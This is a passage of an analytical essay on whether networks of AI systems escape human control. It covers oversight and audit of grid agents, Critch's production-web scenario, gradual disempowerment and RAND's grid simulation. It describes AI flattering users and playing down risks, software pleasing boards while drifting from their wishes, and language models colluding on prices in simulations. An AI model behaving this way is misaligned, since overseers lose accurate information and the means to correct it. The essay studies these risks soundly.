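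The order's definition of AI is much broader than the EU's. It covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. Read literally, this includes the dispatch optimiser, the reorder formula and perhaps the office thermostats. The inventories could therefore be long, but they are less likely to omit an old program that matters.

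Investigating a mistake takes more than knowing that a system exists. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, October 2026) quotes an expert who said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. This is one person's judgement, so it doesn't establish how many utilities have the problem. Wilden also reports that output nobody can audit is holding back wider use of AI in the industry, which suggests that some utilities recognise the problem.

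Part of the difficulty is technical. If the grid operator has saved the forecast, the offers, the line limits and the software version, an investigator can fairly easily rerun a conventional dispatch program and see what produced the result. *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack* (Dvorackova, 2026) explains that AI systems are harder to reproduce because their models can respond differently to the same input, and their data, configurations and policies change.

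AI agents in California review requests to switch off transmission lines. To reconstruct one of their recommendations a year later, an investigator would need the request, the past cases the agent retrieved, its instructions, the exact version of the model and the result of every calculation it ran. The company needs to save all this when the agent makes the recommendation, because the supplier may later replace the model. Even a complete record covers only what the agent read and did, and the reason the agent gives for a recommendation may not be what produced it. People's explanations can also be wrong, but an investigator can at least question the people who gave them.

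### Approval that people can mean

Lawmakers could go further than the EU has and require a person to approve every important decision. A system that has to wait for approval cannot act while no one is watching. Approval also gives a particular person the chance to ask questions, sometimes using knowledge the machine did not use. For example, Claudius and its AI chief executive were ready to sign an illegal contract for onions until an employee mentioned the law. The person approving a decision also has a reason to demand information they can understand.

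The objection is that approval can become a formality. An automatic purchasing system may make a million decisions a week. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them would take about 8,300 hours a week, or more than 200 full-time buyers. The company might hire ten instead and let them approve orders in bulk. For a protection relay, approval is impossible because the relay has to act in a fraction of a second, so requiring it would amount to banning relays.

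Grid outages fall in between. Without the agents, California's analysts need about five minutes per request. If one analyst had to approve the agents' recommendations on a night's 500 requests in an eight-hour shift, each request would get less than a minute. That would still satisfy a rule that required only a person's approval.

A manager can't tell from the number of rejections whether an analyst is reviewing requests carefully. Suppose the agents wrongly pass ten faulty requests and a hurried analyst catches two. The manager sees two rejections, the same number a careful analyst might produce if the agents had made only two mistakes. The manager could find out by slipping in 20 requests with known faults. An analyst who rejects 16 of them is probably providing a useful check, while one who rejects four is adding little more than a signature. Such a test would be closer to what "effectively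 overseen" ought to mean than an inspection of the stop button.

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, has proposed replacing this reliance on individual overseers with oversight by institutions. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that the planned supervision works, and the public could review the case before the agency went ahead. This would suit protection relays, which people can control only through their settings. It would be slower for software that changes every few weeks, and institutions can rubber-stamp decisions too.

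Mandatory approval makes most sense when decisions are few, mistakes are hard to undo, and the person approving has time and independent information. Sending a chip design to the factory fits that description well. Five-minute grid dispatch fits it less well, but a dispatcher makes at most a few hundred approvals a day and can see whether the grid's frequency is holding. A company with a million purchase orders would do better to limit how much the software can spend, check a random sample carefully, and keep records detailed enough to explain the orders that went wrong.

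## Whether the whole can be autonomous when no part is

The EU's oversight duties apply to AI systems one at a time. A company, its suppliers and its customers could all meet these duties for all their software, yet nobody would be responsible for what their systems produce together. This gap leads to a stronger version of Arthur's claim that the economy runs itself. Each system may work as instructed toward a goal that people chose, while nobody directs the network connecting them.

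The whole could be autonomous even if no part is, because a whole can have properties that its parts lack. In the bullwhip effect, for example, a factory's output swings wildly even though every company in the supply chain follows a sensible rule. But those swings don't show that the system is independent of people, so the claim that it is autonomous needs separate evidence.

### The production web

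The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, gave the claim a detailed form. His main example is a fictional network of companies, the production web, which develops in these steps:

1. Software firms sell management assistants that study a company's cash flow, work and communications and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them.
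2. Companies that automate less fall behind, so nearly every industry adopts the software. Some companies even replace their chief executives with it.
3. Highly automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities begin to trade with each other. Together with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, they form a network that needs no input from outside.
4. One company develops software that does engineering work, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace most of the network's workers, who leave with generous payoffs.
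5. Goods become cheap and plentiful, so nobody can prove in court that the companies harm consumers. The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail.
6. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them. By the time everyone is sure, the facilities are too well defended, and too closely tied to people's basic needs, to shut down.
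7. The companies use up or destroy things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water, until people die out.

Critch then varies the details. In one version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, the banks automate and keep the companies' business, while countries with strict rules either loosen them or lose importance. The ending stays the same, and he attributes it to competitive pressure to produce.

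He calls such a pressure a robust agent-agnostic process. It is robust because it recovers from disturbances, and agent-agnostic because it does not depend on who carries out which step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind than to stop that friend alone.

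Critch compares competitive pressure to a control loop because companies that slow down lose business to faster ones. Unlike a thermostat, however, a market has no setpoint that somebody chose and no part that compares current conditions with one. He advises against treating these processes as agents.

The story also relies on companies adopting the most efficient method whenever one exists. A later review was full of praise for the post but objected that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may rebel.

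### Would a company's AI work against its owners?

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, raised a more basic objection in the discussion of Critch's post. He asked why a company's AI would pursue production for its own sake if it served its shareholders. Such an AI, he argued, could automate fully, compete hard and still hand over the proceeds when the shareholders wanted them. It would also warn the board of a coming catastrophe. If food or oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as to secure electricity. Christiano concluded that the story is dangerous only to the extent that individual systems fail to do what their owners want.

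Critch replied that serving the owners is a matter of degree. He imagined a board that meets regularly with its automated chief executive to correct its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the software to act without meeting first, even after it warns that its decisions will fit the board's wishes less well. The software follows its instructions throughout. Other companies' boards do the same, and although every board would prefer that they all stopped, they fail to reach an agreement.

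Critch also warned against treating an almost perfect system as a perfect one, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is nowhere near 1. The result, about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, is the chance of getting a million independent decisions right if each has a 99.99 percent chance of being right. But a company doesn't need every decision to be right as long as someone notices the bad ones and corrects them, so the danger in Critch's example comes mainly from cancelling the meetings.

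Christiano was not persuaded. He considered software that keeps a board content from day to day while drifting from what the board really wants a standard case of misalignment, meaning a failure to do what people want. The two men therefore agree on much of what could go wrong, but disagree about whether to repair the individual systems or the competition between them. The answer depends partly on how much a company loses by continuing to serve people.

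Christiano thought it would lose very little. Suppose the economy as a whole reinvests 99 percent of its income and one owner reinvests only 95 percent. If wealth grows in proportion to the share reinvested, then by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, the owner's share of it has changed by a factor of

$$10{,}000^{\,0.95/0.99\,-\,1} \approx 0.69$$

The owner has lost about a third of that share (Christiano roughly estimated half) but is almost 7,000 times richer. Critch expected the advantage of ignoring human interests to be larger early on, when a faster country could begin to threaten a slower one before either saw a reason to negotiate. He put the chance of human extinction through such a race at 10 percent or more, a personal judgement that nobody can check against data.

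Another participant doubted that governments would let it happen. The United States and China already regulate companies for reasons much less serious than extinction, and a handful of powerful governments could probably reach an agreement. But a different comment weakened Christiano's case. A company can raise its share price by poisoning the place where its shareholders live, so an AI that maximised the share price would not necessarily serve them.

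Critch's reply does show that obedient systems could together produce an outcome that none of their owners wants. This is a familiar result of failed bargaining, as when fishing fleets empty a sea of fish, and it can happen without the network having a goal.

### Companies and machines that command resources

Christiano's argument takes for granted that people own the companies and receive what they produce. The economist Anton Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, dropped that assumption. Economists usually treat people as agents who consume and machines as objects in which people invest. Korinek describes both as entities that absorb resources to maintain, improve or multiply themselves, and that supply labour. In his model,

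$$X^h + X^m = F(A^h L^h,\; A^m L^m,\; T)$$

where X is what people (h) and machines (m) absorb, L is the labour they supply, A is their productivity and T is something nobody can make more of, such as land. F is the economy's total output.

Suppose each machine uses 10 units of output a year. If it adds 15 units, people have 5 more, but if it adds only 8, they have 2 fewer and compete with machines for output. Korinek thinks the main danger comes from the factor T, because even productive machines could outbid people for land or energy. He suggests guaranteeing people a subsistence income or reserving some property for them.

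Machines in this model can gain resources without being conscious. They can do so through trade, by being more productive or more patient, or outside the market, as computer viruses already do. Korinek concludes that an economy "of the machines by the machines for the machines" is possible.

He also thought the process might have begun. In an article from the Darden School of Business, where he taught, he named Google and Facebook as the most tangible AI agents of the day and pointed to the $20 billion that technology companies had spent on server farms in 2018. But executives approved that spending, presumably because they expected a return for shareholders. The equation would be the same whether server farms ran for their owners' benefit or their own, so the amount a machine absorbs is not evidence of whose goal it serves. The model makes an economy without people conceivable but does not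 establish that one is forming.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how today's economy might turn into something like Korinek's. It argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people tolerably well because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, consumers account for about 70 percent of spending, and about 60 percent of GDP goes to labour. If AI takes over the work, companies and governments will have less reason to serve people, and people will have less money and bargaining power to steer them with.

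A remedy in one area may cause problems in another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but the government no longer depends on their taxes. Governments funded by oil revenue already depend less on their citizens. The milder outcome is that people stay prosperous but lose influence, and the worst is that they can no longer afford land, energy or food.

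Kulveit and colleagues do not think this has already happened. They write that people have handed only a small share of choices to software for trading, logistics and recommendations, and that individuals still guide most economic activity. Because they take the danger very seriously, their description is notable evidence against the idea that the economy is autonomous today.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online critique, mainly objects that people would still own the capital. If AI did all the work and earned no wages, all income would go to the owners. Competition would not obviously change this, because an owner can let AI invest without supervision and still keep the profit. It seems more likely that a few people would become very rich and powerful than that everyone would lose power. The critique rates everyone losing power, even though AI does what its owners want, as roughly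 ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

It also includes a version of the argument that is less vulnerable to this objection. In this version, companies compete to sell AI that flatters its users and plays down long-term risks. Customers like this AI and adopt beliefs that justify using it. People who insist on truthful AI use less AI and own a shrinking share of the economy. People give up control through a long series of choices, without any machine seizing it.

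A loyal AI adviser for every person might help people notice this. But *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* argues that states and corporations pursue goals too, so personal advisers would help only at the margin.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that such scenarios contain feedback that speeds the process up but none that slows it down. People who lose work or influence tend to organise. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters have used strikes to demand rules on AI. The Luddites had little lasting success, so resistance does not guarantee that people keep control, but it makes a smooth, unopposed decline hard to believe.

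### Older accounts of runaway systems

Jedlička criticizes these scenarios as technological determinism, the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and overpowers society, and cites Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977). Winner, a political theorist, studied the fear that technology had escaped human control. He described "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their goals to suit the means they have. Amazon's targets for how many purchasing decisions managers should leave to the software may be an example, because people set the targets but the technology influenced what they asked for.

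In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are to be expected in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and are tightly coupled, meaning that one event quickly leads to the next with little slack between them. The Iberian blackout fits this description. Purchasing is more loosely coupled, since stock in a warehouse can absorb a mistake for days. Critch adds that tight coupling can spread, because engineers often fix the problems it causes by adding more tight coupling.

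David Woods, who coined the phrase "strong silent automation", expects similar trouble from software agents. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) starts with a failure at Amazon Web Services on 20 October 2025 that took down many seemingly unrelated services. Outages followed within about a month at Microsoft's Azure and at Cloudflare, on which much of the internet also relies. Woods does not attribute these outages to AI agents, but uses them to warn of what could happen when companies give agents more authority, because an agent can act correctly on its model of the world when the world has since changed.

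He also summarises a study by Rayo and colleagues of 18 aviation incidents and accidents. In some, one automated system hid another's fault, or compensated for it until the aircraft was in an unusual state from which the crew could hardly recover. In others, hidden connections allowed separate backups to fail together. Crews were central to correcting the problems, which they did by changing which systems were in control. These cases can illustrate how such failures develop, but not how often they occur.

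### RAND's simulated grid

Researchers at RAND tried to produce an effect of this kind in a model. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, adapted an existing simulation in which generators choose how much power to produce and aggregators choose how much to take for their customers. The total welfare of the system is, in simplified form,

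$$W = \text{benefits} - \text{costs} - \lambda\,|\text{demand} - \text{supply}|$$

where λ is large, so that any mismatch between demand and supply is expensive. At each step, one randomly chosen operator may change its decision, unless a network fault has cut it off. The operator chooses an option worth u with a probability proportional to $e^{Tu}$, where T controls how strongly it favours the best option. If T is 1, an option worth 3 units less than the best is still about a twentieth as likely. Operators therefore make a bad choice now and then.

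In the main experiment, "AI" meant a wider menu. Operators with AI could choose any permitted amount of power, while the others could choose only amounts close to their current one. The team gave AI to between one and twelve operators of each type and ran each set-up 50 times for 1,000 steps. The values below are total welfare in the model's own units, where values nearer zero are better:

| Operators with the wide menu | Result |
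|---|---|
| None | About −970,000 |
| One of each type | About −15,000 |
| Three of each type | About −16,000 |
| Six, ten or twelve of each type | Fast improvement at first, but a growing number of runs then slid towards about −4,500,000 |

A few operators with AI thus improved matters greatly, but many made the grid unstable. To see why, suppose supply matches demand and the operator of a generator producing 100 MW makes a rare bad choice. If the operator can change output by only 10 MW, the gap is small and the next operator can close it. If the operator can choose any output, the generator may drop to zero. Ten operators limited to 10 MW changes would then each have to raise output by 10 MW, and another operator free to choose any output might make the gap worse before they had finished.

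RAND's popular summary gives a different reason, that operators without AI struggled to make sense of the others' moves, but the model doesn't include this confusion. Its cautious operators steadied the system because their own mistakes were small.

Tapia and colleagues tested three other advantages that AI might bring: more frequent decisions, fewer lost connections and a stronger preference for the best option. None caused a similar decline. The team could not fully reproduce the original simulation, which had settled near the bad value and so had no better state to decline from. The decline may therefore come partly from their version of the model. They describe the work as exploratory, and the model leaves out overloaded lines and cascading failures, which turn a local fault into a blackout.

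The simulation also has no authority that can direct several operators at once. The researchers think such an authority might have prevented the failures. Real grids such as PJM's have one, so the simulation is better evidence about many independent operators than about a grid with a central dispatcher. Tapia and colleagues recommend human oversight or limits on what AI may choose. Their results support the limits more directly, because the operators without AI helped only by making small changes, and a cap on the size of each change would ensure that too.

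### Three meanings of "out of control"

People who say a network of machines is out of control may mean that nobody foresaw what it would do, that nobody can stop it, or that it pursues a goal of its own. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others.

Connected parts can produce unforeseen results even when most of them do roughly what their designers intended, as happened with the bullwhip effect, the blackout and the cloud outages. But unforeseen results are also common without any software. As Jedlička recalls, a rumour that a bank is failing can ruin a healthy bank, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Unforeseen results are a reason to study the connections between machines, but they are weak evidence of autonomy.

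Whether anyone can stop a process depends on who is trying and how long they have. Nobody could stop the Spanish relays in the last seconds, but Spain began to change its rules within months. A single company may be unable to leave a race that a government could end. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) usefully distinguishes having little influence now from having permanently lost every realistic means of regaining it. People routinely delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the objectives, the rules and the people in charge, as they have with the grids, warehouses and factories considered so far. The evidence supports a brief or local loss of control, but not a permanent one.

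Dependence can still make control harder. A grid operator can replace the dispatch program or change its objective but cannot simply switch it off. Kulveit and colleagues propose measures that would show whether this dependence is growing across the economy, including AI's share of GDP, its share of major corporate decisions and how much money it spends without supervision. These would be more informative than Arthur's count of automated processes because they track who decides.

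None of these cases or models gives good evidence that a network has a goal of its own, and even researchers who study the danger rarely claim that one does. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, with many agents involved and no single one behind it. A network can look purposeful because it persists. If one route to higher production closes, companies find another, much as a city's bakers buy flour elsewhere when a mill burns down. Each baker wants to stay in business, and that is enough to explain why the bread supply continues without supposing that it has a goal of its own. The price cartels that some language models formed in simulated vending competitions have a similar explanation, since each model had instructions to make money.

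To show that a network has a goal of its own, investigators would need evidence that its members' goals cannot explain. The test in *Discovering Agents* changes only the effects of a system's actions, so a test for a network would also have to change what its members want. Investigators would first name the supposed goal, such as rising production, so that they could not fit it to the results afterwards. Suppose the owners of a hundred automated companies then told their software to cut production by a tenth, and a law ensured that none of them lost business by doing so. If production fell, the owners were directing the network. It would be much more troubling if production held up through new orders or new companies that no owner had asked for, and did so again after engineers had closed that route. Investigators would still have to rule out delays, faults and people who profited in secret.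 They would also have to rule out one company's AI disobeying its owner, since that would make a part autonomous without showing that the whole was.
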